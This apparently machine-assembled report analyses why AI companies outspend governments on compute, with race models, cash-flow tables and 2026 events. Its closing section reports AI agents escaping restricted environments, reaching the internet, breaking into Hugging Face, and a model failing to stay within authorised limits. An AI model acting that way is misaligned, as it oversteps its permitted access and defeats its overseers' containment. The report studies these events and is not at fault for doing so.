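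The private total can't include all of the hyperscalers' capex, because four of them spent more than $285.9 billion on capex in 2025. It does include money that AI companies spend on salaries and other costs. Adding private investment to capex would count some money twice, because an AI developer may rent chips with investors' money, and the cloud company may then use the rent to buy more chips.

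These corrections would change the ratio but are unlikely to reverse it. For instance, adding the $600 million machines to the 2024 awards would still leave the public figure at about $7 billion, roughly 1% of what the largest companies plan to spend in 2026.

### What the machines are for

Governments usually build a few machines for research, while a large technology company may need dozens to serve customers around the world. Scientists can queue for time on a shared computer, but chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, so the company must buy more chips as usage grows. Each additional customer brings in some revenue to help pay for those chips. A national laboratory that finishes more simulations gets better science but no income to buy another machine.

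How companies use their chips supports this explanation. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its compute for frontier AI and half for recommending posts and advertisements.

Pilz and colleagues also found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Some of the extra capacity probably went to experiments, which this comparison leaves out. Even so, the gap suggests that companies were buying machines for much more than one final training run.

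Purpose explains why companies own many sites better than it explains why their largest sites grew so quickly. In Epoch AI's figures, companies' total computing power grew at the same rate as that of their leading machines. The total should have grown faster if companies had been adding sites much faster than they were enlarging them. The two rates were also nearly equal in the public sector. However, the comparison may miss many smaller company sites, because companies often announce only their largest ones.

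Governments have also kept building computing clusters. Stanford HAI's count, based on Epoch AI's data, shows that the number of clusters governments own or share with companies grew nearly sevenfold in North America between 2018 and 2025, to 41. In Europe and Central Asia it rose from 3 to 44, largely through a joint European supercomputing programme, and China had 85. The public sector's share still fell during those years, so a shortage of public projects can't be the main explanation. Most of these projects were much smaller than the companies' largest ones.

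### Slow budgets and slow procurement

Public budgets for supercomputers have grown steadily for decades, but companies outpaced that growth. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the 64-bit speed of the TOP500's leading machine grew 1.45-fold a year from 1994 to 2023. They attribute the TOP500's slower growth partly to the gradual rise in budgets for government-funded projects. The 16-bit speed of the leading public AI machines grew faster, at 1.9-fold a year, partly because chips improved most at low precision.

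Government spending on individual machines grew more slowly than company spending. Summit cost about $200 million, and Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each, while the record cost of a company's machine rose from about $900 million to $7 billion in nine months.

Slow procurement could leave a government behind even if it had plenty of money. Chips improve quickly, so a machine that takes years to approve, order and install may start work with old hardware.

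Companies have strong reasons to hurry. In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. That is more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled. If the loss rose in proportion to size, a year's delay at the 300-megawatt Colossus 1 would cost more than $1.5 billion.

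xAI behaved as one would expect of a company facing such losses. It opened Colossus 1 before the TVA's board had approved its grid supply or the county had issued a permit for its gas turbines. A laboratory that opens a machine late loses research time, but it doesn't lose paying customers to a rival.

Delay alone can't explain why the gap kept widening. Suppose governments spent as much as companies but got each machine two years late. The speed of the leading company machines grows 2.7-fold a year, so the leading public machines would have 1 ÷ 2.7², or about 14%, of their speed. That share would stay constant because both groups would grow at the same rate. In fact, the leading public machines grew more slowly, which would require either ever-longer delays or lower spending by governments than by companies.

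A fixed delay could matter for a while after a sudden jump in spending. A machine that a government budgeted for before ChatGPT appeared might open in 2024 or 2025 with no allowance for the boom, and the public sector would then look further behind than its current plans implied. This may partly explain the large gap in March 2025. But Pilz and colleagues don't include procurement speed in their explanation, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for slow-growing budgets.

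### Renting instead of owning

Governments can also rent computing power from companies, which would reduce the share they own without reducing what they can use. Stanford HAI notes that public bodies can use many private clusters through commercial cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent too, so a developer can be at the frontier without owning its machines.

Governments probably did not replace much of the missing capacity by renting chips. Stanford HAI counted about $0.8 billion in US federal contracts and similar agreements for AI in 2024. If all of that had been spent on renting chips, it would have paid for about a twentieth of the cloud compute that OpenAI reportedly bought for $16 billion in 2025. Some agencies probably also rent chips through general cloud contracts that Stanford HAI doesn't count as AI, and researchers can use grants to pay for cloud time, but this extra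 spending would have to be very large to close the gap.

Renting also suits small jobs better than frontier training. Pilz and colleagues note that university researchers often can't afford more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time, and have to work with smaller models. The option to rent may have made it easier for governments to do without large machines of their own and accept a falling share of ownership, but it doesn't explain how companies came to buy so many chips.

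### Who trains the largest models

Universities lost their lead in training large models over roughly the same period. A 2024 study by Besiroglu and others, cited by Pilz and colleagues, found that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

In an appendix, Pilz and colleagues list the 25 models in Epoch AI's records that had used the most training compute as of March 2025. Companies developed all 25, and none came from a university or a government laboratory, although Saudi Aramco, which made one of them, is a state-controlled oil company. This group is narrower than the one Besiroglu and others studied, so the academic share did not necessarily fall from 10% to zero between 2023 and 2025. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 report says that private companies account for the majority of frontier model releases, but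 it gives no exact share.

Companies also seem to have taken the lead in training models before they owned most of the known machines. Pilz and colleagues compare training runs only with company machines from 2019 onward, because companies carried out the vast majority of the runs. Much of the public computing power was used for other work. This fits the explanation that companies first had a commercial use for large models and then bought machines to suit it.

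Companies can still train models on public machines. Pilz and colleagues think that the French company Mistral probably trained Mistral Large, one of the 25, on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. Public developers can likewise train models on machines that companies own.

### Did governments choose not to compete?

A competing explanation is that governments could have kept up but chose not to. This is quite plausible for a single machine, since the United States had the money and skill to build a public equivalent of Colossus 1. That system cost an estimated $7 billion, which is about 0.02% of US GDP and not much more than the federal government awarded for AI in 2024. American laboratories also knew how to build the world's fastest computers and paid less for their chips than companies did.

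Some federal decisions fit this reading. The government spread most of its AI money over more than 22,000 grants instead of concentrating it on a few large machines. According to Stanford HAI, an executive order in January 2025 directed the government to speed up construction of frontier data centres on federal land, including Energy Department land. Companies were to compete for leases on the sites, so the department, which owned the Frontier and El Capitan supercomputers, would help companies build the next generation of machines.

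However, a government can fail to build something without seriously considering it. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, a legislature would have needed unusual confidence in the technology to spend billions on a machine for training later models. The scientists who used the public machines wanted high-precision simulations and had no large group of customers waiting for an AI product. Companies could start with smaller systems, see whether people paid for the results and then spend more. The investment cycle and the different purposes of the machines help explain why governments would have chosen not to build one, so the rival reading mostly adds to those causes rather than replacing them.

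Priorities also become a less convincing explanation as the amounts grow. A government could have built one Colossus if it had made that a priority, but matching the largest American companies in 2026 would cost about 2% of GDP in a single year. By the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers had 71% of the world's AI compute, so a government would have had to build many such systems to catch up. Without paying users, it would have had to cover the cost with taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere.

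The European Union has now decided to compete, at least in part. According to a policy brief by interface, a European think tank, it plans five "AI gigafactories" for training and running frontier models, each with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents. That minimum is half what Colossus 1 had in March 2025. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital cost, which implies a total of around €60 billion.

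## Why might a company treat AI as a matter of survival?

A company may spend heavily on AI because it expects a good return, or because it fears what will happen if a competitor develops better AI first. A fearful company may spend more than an ordinary profit calculation would justify. This could help explain why companies bought so many more chips than governments did, even if no government encouraged them.

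### The argument

The survival argument makes three claims about AI markets:

1. AI may replace a company's main product.
2. Companies that take an early lead may keep it.
3. A company that waits will not be able to catch up.

If all three are true, each company should invest now even if the expected return is poor, whether or not a government urges it to. The argument also depends on at least one competitor investing. If all the others waited, a company could wait too without falling behind.

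The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* that competition pushes companies to invest in AI quickly. It says a company with no rivals could take its time, even if it knew that AI would be as transformative as the internet. The company could wait for some revenue, see how new cooling systems performed and change its designs as chips improved. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can't do this, because whenever one of them builds more, the others have a reason to follow. Land, electricity and labour are also scarce, so a company that waits may find that its rivals have already taken them. Sequoia describes the position of smaller companies this way: "If you do not move now, you will never get another chance."

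Sequoia invests in start-ups and welcomes the building boom as effectively a subsidy for them, so it is not a neutral observer. It also wrote the essay earlier in the boom, when it put the whole cloud market at $250 billion, about a third of what four companies planned to spend on capital in 2026.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also describes an "(existential) race for market share" among AI developers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the race leads developers to neglect rare but catastrophic risks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is more worried about the financial risk. It warned that the hyperscalers were all making the same huge bet because they believed only a handful of companies would dominate the market (Fortune, 2026).

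The second premise may not be necessary. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that leads fade. In its model, the price a company can charge depends on how its AI compares with the best available. A leader that stops investing therefore loses value at the rate δ₀ + δ₁g, where δ₀ is ordinary depreciation, g is the speed at which the frontier advances and δ₁ measures how much that advance hurts the company. The company then fears ever stopping, whereas if leads lasted it would fear missing its only chance. But this result depends on customers always wanting something close to the best model. If last year's model were good enough for most of them, the leader could slow down.

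### What an incumbent stands to lose

Economists have long disagreed about whether a dominant company has much reason to innovate. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a secure monopolist gains little from a new technology, because the new profits mostly replace profits it already has. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist could also lose its existing profits if a rival gets the technology first. It may therefore have more to gain than anyone else from getting it first.

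Both can be right. Suppose a company earns 100 from its current product and would earn 120 with a new technology.

| | Incumbent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the new technology | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent gets it first | 120 | 0 |
| The rival gets it first | 30 | 60 |

The technology is worth 20 to the incumbent if there is no rival (120 − 100), but 90 if the rival will otherwise get it (120 − 30). It is worth 60 to the rival, which starts with nothing.

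If the two companies bid for the technology, the incumbent can win by paying just over 60, which leaves it with just under 60. That is better than the 30 it would have if it lost the auction. Compared with the previous year, though, the purchase looks like a terrible investment, because the company has spent 60 to raise its profit by 20. The "poor return" in the survival argument often means that the company ends up worse off than before the threat appeared, but better off than if it had done nothing.

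The incumbent outbids the rival because a monopoly earns more (120) than the two companies would earn together if they competed (30 + 60 = 90). If the rival could earn 95 instead of 60, perhaps by reaching customers the incumbent couldn't, the rival would outbid the incumbent.

The incumbent also has to believe in the threat. If it does nothing and the rival succeeds with probability *p*, the value of getting the technology is:

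120 − [100 × (1 − *p*) + 30 × *p*] = 20 + 70*p*

This exceeds the rival's 60 only when *p* is above about 57%. So an incumbent that thinks a new technology will probably fail can rationally let a challenger spend more on it, but may find out too late that it was wrong.

AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, is an example of a company with little to fear. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, writes that AT&T's laboratory invented the answering machine, the speakerphone and the fibre-optic cable, but that the company chose not to release them because they might undermine its business. This fits Arrow's argument only partly. AT&T lacked a reason to sell these inventions, but it did pay for a great deal of research, and Corrigan thinks its monopoly profits helped make that possible.

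A research race is also less certain than an auction, because a company can spend billions on AI and still come second. If spending gave the incumbent only an even chance of beating the rival, that spending would be worth up to 45 to the incumbent instead of 90. The incumbent is also better off while nobody succeeds, since it keeps earning 100 and the challenger earns nothing. In an uncertain race, the challenger may therefore be in more of a hurry.

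### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors would cut safety to win a future race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

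A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, but at 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how a company under existential pressure would see it.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. But the team also had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

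*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

A team's choice of safety level also depends on what it knows about the other teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team, divided by *e*. This is just low enough that the second team would have to take too much risk to overtake it.

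The table applies the formulas with µ set at 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk, nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. So does a higher µ, because teams then gain less by cutting safety. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

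The surprising result is that teams are safest when they don't know who is ahead, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take risks.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that only one team wins, that the others gain nothing except any satisfaction they take in the winner's success, and that cutting safety always speeds up development. Trout points out that the last assumption is often false for everyday faults, since a company that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts would gain customers. He thinks the trade-off is more realistic for rare catastrophes, which customers don't see.

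The teams also can't buy more capability. They get it by chance and choose only how careful to be, so the model can explain why a frightened company would skip safety tests but not why it would buy 200,000 chips. The mathematics is the same whether the teams are companies or countries.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and everyone suffers equally from a catastrophe. Because the harm is the same whoever causes it, it does not affect each competitor's decision about when to move. Competitors may therefore race even when the expected outcome is negative for them, under conditions the paper calls a "suicide region".

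### From safety to spending

More recent models include computing power and money. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that divide their compute among customers, safety research and research to make their models more capable. The laboratories are in a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the laboratories compete, and 69 months if a common rule sets the same research share for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

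Gan separates two reasons why laboratories hurry. They compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the catastrophic risk it creates. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes less, and the average over both orders is 65%. These figures are for a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the average falls to 44%.

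However, Gan partly assumes the importance of the contest. He supposes that competing laboratories put half of their compute into capability research, then sets the effect of speed on the chance of winning so that they choose this split. At that pace, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience for profits and the shared risk together justify forgoing only 0.75 points of that reduction, so the contest has to account for the rest. This shows how strong the contest would need to be, rather than how strong it is. Gan calls the numbers illustrative. He also assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so his model doesn't explain why companies buy chips.

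*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), models companies competing for a few dominant positions, using values based on company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much when demand responds less to price.

The invented example shows how such over-investment can arise. When the rival gets the technology, it earns 60 and the incumbent loses 70. Much of the prize is money that one company takes from another, so the companies together will spend more to win it than the technology adds to total profits. Even if that is too much investment for society, each company in Rungcharoenkitkul's race could still reasonably hope to make a profit.

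*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) goes further, arguing that if returns rise exponentially with a model's skill, companies invest as much as they can afford, and for most of them the investment doesn't pay off. That conclusion holds only if the best model earns far more than one that is nearly as good.

### Incumbents and start-ups

A large company fears losing a business it already has. If users moved from web search to chatbots, for instance, a search company could lose much of its advertising revenue. It might still survive on its other businesses, and it can fund its AI investment from existing profits. Sequoia suggests that the cloud companies may even overbuild defensively, because few competitors could withstand the same losses.

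Start-ups have no old business to protect and usually spend more than they earn. What worries them is their runway, the time left before the money runs out:

runway in months = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

A start-up with $12 billion in cash that spends $1.5 billion a month and takes in $0.5 billion will run out of money in a year. It has to raise more before then, and investors will want evidence that it is keeping up with its competitors. Trout argues that a start-up that fails to gain ground, or to increase its revenue as promised, can lose its backers. It may then have to close or sell itself to owners who want faster growth.

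By Trout's figures from early 2025, OpenAI was worth about 75 times its last annual revenue and Anthropic about 30 times. OpenAI had spent more than $5 billion on research and development the year before, roughly one and a half times its revenue. Investors pay such prices only if they expect very rapid growth, so a start-up could have a good year by ordinary standards and still disappoint them. Trout treats xAI as a special case because the world's richest man backed it.

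Fear for survival can also make a start-up spend less. *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying in February 2026 that if he bought enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. A few months later, Anthropic had too little compute and rented Colossus 1. A start-up can fail by buying too much compute as well as too little, but the survival argument usually covers only the danger of buying too little.

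Large companies have more room for error, but it is limited, and investing to protect themselves could put them in more danger. Fortune reports that the five largest hyperscalers were on course to spend over $1 trillion on AI-related capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026 combined. According to the BIS, this spending was growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow, and some were borrowing to cover the difference. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that committing money early through debt makes a bust more likely. In a bust, companies forced to sell AI hardware would get low prices because it has few other uses, and companies that had financed one another would be exposed to one another's losses.

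### Is the prize worth racing for?

The survival argument is weaker if competitors can copy a new model quickly. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are one way this can happen. Suppose the profits in the earlier example are annual, and that the two companies earn 45 each once both have the technology. Being first is then worth 90 a year to the incumbent, but only while its lead lasts, so a three-month lead would be worth 22.5 and a two-year lead 180.

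If rivals could copy instantly, a company would gain nothing by being first. Gan reaches the same result for laboratories that publish all their findings immediately. None can get ahead, and they slow to the pace that a common rule would set. He adds that, in practice, open releases are delayed and laboratories keep some research private.

Corrigan cites a well-known finding that supports the same conclusion. Competition encourages innovation up to a point, but too much of it discourages companies from investing, partly because competitors can copy their advances and partly because low profits leave them with less to spend.

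Copying doesn't remove the threat to an old product, though. In the example, the incumbent still falls from 100 to 45. A copied model also needs chips, and a company without data centres can't serve many customers. Fast imitation therefore weakens the case for racing to train the best model more than the case for building computing capacity.

A company that is short of capacity can sometimes rent it later. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from a direct competitor, which suggests the third premise is too strong. But Anthropic already had a successful product and could afford the rent. A company that had fallen behind in both models and revenue would have found renting much harder.

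### Could companies agree to slow down?

If racing hurts every company, they have a reason to agree on a slower pace, but each would also have a reason to break the agreement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly thought they couldn't safely slow down on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.

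Gan's results support them. When only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow partway, and risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. He expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in his model each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

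Secrecy makes agreements harder to keep. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share the risk of a disaster. The companies race indefinitely if the risk is low and don't if it is high, but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. In contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance makes a race safer, but the teams in their model choose once and have no agreement to check. Companies that have promised to slow down need to know whether the others are keeping the promise.

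Companies could also make winning matter less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates that companies would have no incentive to race at a loss if clauses committed the winner to share enough of its exceptional profits. Armstrong and colleagues propose sharing technology or merging teams. Such arrangements would weaken the survival argument, but the need for them suggests that companies acting alone have a reason to race.

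### Fear, ambition or belief?

A company might invest just as heavily because its leaders want to build the most powerful technology in history, or because they are convinced it will be enormously profitable. Trout thinks AI leaders genuinely believe that whoever wins the race will decide the fate of humanity. That belief could make a company race even if losing posed no threat to its business.

The economic models can't distinguish between these motives. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a founder who hates losing has the same high enmity as one who fears bankruptcy. Gan's estimate of the strength of the contest would likewise include the effect of anything that made companies want to be first.

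Sequoia's thought experiment does better at separating belief from competition. Someone who believed in AI and had no rivals would still build a lot, but more slowly, so belief explains the size of the investment and competition explains its speed. This argument is persuasive for data centres built years ahead of demand. It is less persuasive for a company that is already turning customers away, which would want more chips quickly even without competitors.

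The motives do lead to different predictions. A company that invests mainly out of fear should slow down if it can verify that its rivals have slowed down. A company with enough paying customers to fill each new data centre would have much less reason to slow down.

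## Do AI companies act as if their survival were at stake?

AI companies behave partly as the survival argument predicts. In the first nine months of 2026, five of the largest technology companies spent more on data centres and other long-lived assets than their businesses brought in. But that autumn OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed training, which a company afraid of falling behind should be very reluctant to do. Nearly all of this behaviour has other possible explanations, the most important being customer demand.

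### What executives have said

In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Chatbots threatened Google's search advertising revenue. Three years later, OpenAI sounded the alarm after Google launched its Gemini 3 model. Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025) reports that Amodei said Anthropic hadn't needed a code red, partly because it sells mainly to businesses rather than consumers.

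Managers can easily declare a code red, though, and may do so to hurry their staff when the company is in no real danger. Google's search revenue was still growing in the middle of 2024, a year and a half after its code red.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also defended heavy spending to investors. In July 2024, a Barclays analyst asked him whether the cloud companies might have built too much by the following year. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to the transcript from Google's parent company, Alphabet (2024). He explained that Google could use any surplus equipment elsewhere in its business.

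A company doesn't have to fear for its life to think this way. Shops face the same problem when they order stock, and economists have a standard rule for it. If each missing unit costs *m* in lost profit and each unused unit costs *u*, the company should keep building until:

probability of having enough capacity = *m* ÷ (*m* + *u*)

If a missing unit costs four times as much as an unused one, the company should build enough to meet demand in 80% of cases. For Google, the cost of an unused unit (*u*) is fairly low, because search, YouTube and the cloud business can all use the same machines. If Google's survival were at stake, the cost of a missing unit (*m*) would be enormous and the percentage would move towards 100%, but Pichai's remark doesn't show how large he thought *m* was.

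Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in September 2025. He told a podcast that misspending "a couple of hundred billion" dollars would be "very unfortunate" but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). If superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people, arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be "out of position" for the most important technology in history. He also thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). He was describing a huge missed opportunity, not the end of Meta, so his words are better evidence of ambition than of fear.

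Both men had budgets to defend, and Zuckerberg also had a political audience. At a White House dinner that month, he told President Trump that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A live microphone then caught him apologising to Trump because he "wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with". Meta's finance chief later explained that the sum covered all planned American investment, including business operations. The companies' accounts are a better guide than such figures.

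### Spending more than comes in

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it pays for long-lived assets. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex, and the company can use it to pay shareholders, repay debt or save. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, added up these figures for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The first two amounts for 2025 in the table are calculated from the growth rates and free cash flow he gives.

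| Five companies together | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | about $421 billion | $542.9 billion |
| Capex | about $277 billion | $556.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $143.5 billion | −$14 billion |
| Share buybacks | $81.8 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Dividends | $33.9 billion | $37 billion |

Capital spending rose from about 66% of operating cash flow to 103%, the first time it had passed 100% in data going back to 2011. Shareholders bore much of the cost. Alphabet and Meta bought back $66.5 billion of their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in the same months of 2026.

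These companies are not yet risking their survival. Their combined deficit was less than 3% of their operating cash flow, and they still paid $37 billion in dividends. If they thought their survival might depend on every dollar, they could have kept that money too, although cutting a dividend tends to frighten the investors a company hopes to borrow from.

The totals also hide large differences between companies. The table below gives figures for the third quarter of 2026, mostly from the Chinese business press report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). The companies don't all count capex the same way, and Microsoft's figure includes equipment it leases.

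| Company | Capex | Free cash flow | Sales growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% (cloud) |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% (cloud) |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | 48% (Azure cloud) |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | 26% (whole company) |

Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in that quarter. Alphabet raised $29 billion of debt and sold about $12.4 billion of shares. Some of Alphabet's deficit came from a $5.2 billion European fine and from building up a stock of its TPU chips to sell to other companies, rather than from data centres.

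Demand could explain most of this spending. The three cloud businesses are growing very quickly, and Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future sales, 73% more than a year earlier. A growing company can easily have negative free cash flow even if every investment is profitable. Suppose a machine costs $100 and brings in $30 a year for five years, starting the year after purchase, for a total profit of $50. A company that buys one machine in the first year, two in the second and four in the third will have free cash flow of −$100, −$170 and −$310 in those years.

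Meta's spending is harder to explain by demand because Meta doesn't have a large cloud business. Its capex came to 54% of its revenue in the third quarter. Meta recovers some of this money because AI helps it choose advertisements, but customers aren't waiting to buy the superintelligence that Zuckerberg wants to build. Ambition or fear must therefore explain more of the spending at Meta than at Microsoft.

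A wish to please shareholders explains little of this spending. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, fell by more than 5.8% in October as investors doubted that AI spending would pay off soon enough. Alphabet's shares dropped by more than 12% on 29 October, their worst day since the company went public. Yet *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies in the table above expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January forecasts. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers had delivered some computing capacity late.

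The spending will probably continue to strain their finances. The credit rating agency S&P expects these four companies, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute

In December 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that companies had to take risks to stay competitive and to counter authoritarian states, but that some of his rivals were "YOLO-ing", or betting recklessly. Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble* (2025) reports that he planned for the low end of his revenue forecasts to avoid buying too much compute.

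Demand then far exceeded those plans, and Anthropic raised more money than Amodei's caution would have suggested. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest listing in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Even that would cover only about 26 months of its payments to SpaceX at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. But Anthropic was raising money for more than survival. It had already had two profitable quarters in a row, as Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and it needed more chips to serve its customers.

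OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the US government should "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans, meaning taxpayers would cover lenders' losses if OpenAI couldn't repay. She later withdrew the suggestion. Her suggestion is consistent with OpenAI wanting to take risks that private lenders would refuse or charge heavily for. But a guarantee makes borrowing cheaper, so a company in no danger would welcome one too.

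### A safety pledge gives way

Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, weakened a central safety promise in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is stronger evidence than executives' remarks because Anthropic had good reason not to make it. The old pledge was part of the reputation for safety that helps the company recruit staff. But Anthropic may have had a motive other than fear for its own survival. It could believe that if it stopped, less careful developers would build the most powerful AI instead. Amodei often makes a version of this argument about authoritarian states. That belief would lead to the same policy even if Anthropic's owners and managers didn't mind losing money.

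### The pauses of autumn 2026

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

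OpenAI had practical reasons to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July, when agents in one of its tests broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Another escape could have brought lawsuits or government intervention. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that safety concerns had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, which would have made it a poor product as well as a dangerous one.

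Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would begin pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. He said no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making Anthropic's models more capable moved to safety and security teams.

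Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead. Google wasn't waiting and had released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out.

Does this refute the survival argument? It refutes a strict version in which a company must always go as fast as it can. A company may also fear that a disaster of its own making would destroy it, and then a pause makes sense if:

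fall in the chance of disaster × cost of disaster > rise in the chance of losing the race × cost of losing

If a ruinous accident and losing the race would each destroy the company, they are equally bad for it, and only their probabilities matter. Suppose a six-week delay cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 3% and raises the chance of losing the race from 20% to 21%. The company should wait. A year's delay might cut the chance of an accident to 1% but raise the chance of losing to 50%. The company should then carry on. A company that fears for its survival can therefore justify a brief pause on its own, but has much more reason to avoid a long one.

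Anthropic's circumstances fit this weaker version. Karpf thought in September that the company was winning the race, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is ahead can spend part of its lead on safety. Anthropic's February policy includes the same condition. The company had just raised a great deal of money by selling shares, so it was in little danger of running out. It had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and its smaller research projects continued during the delay.

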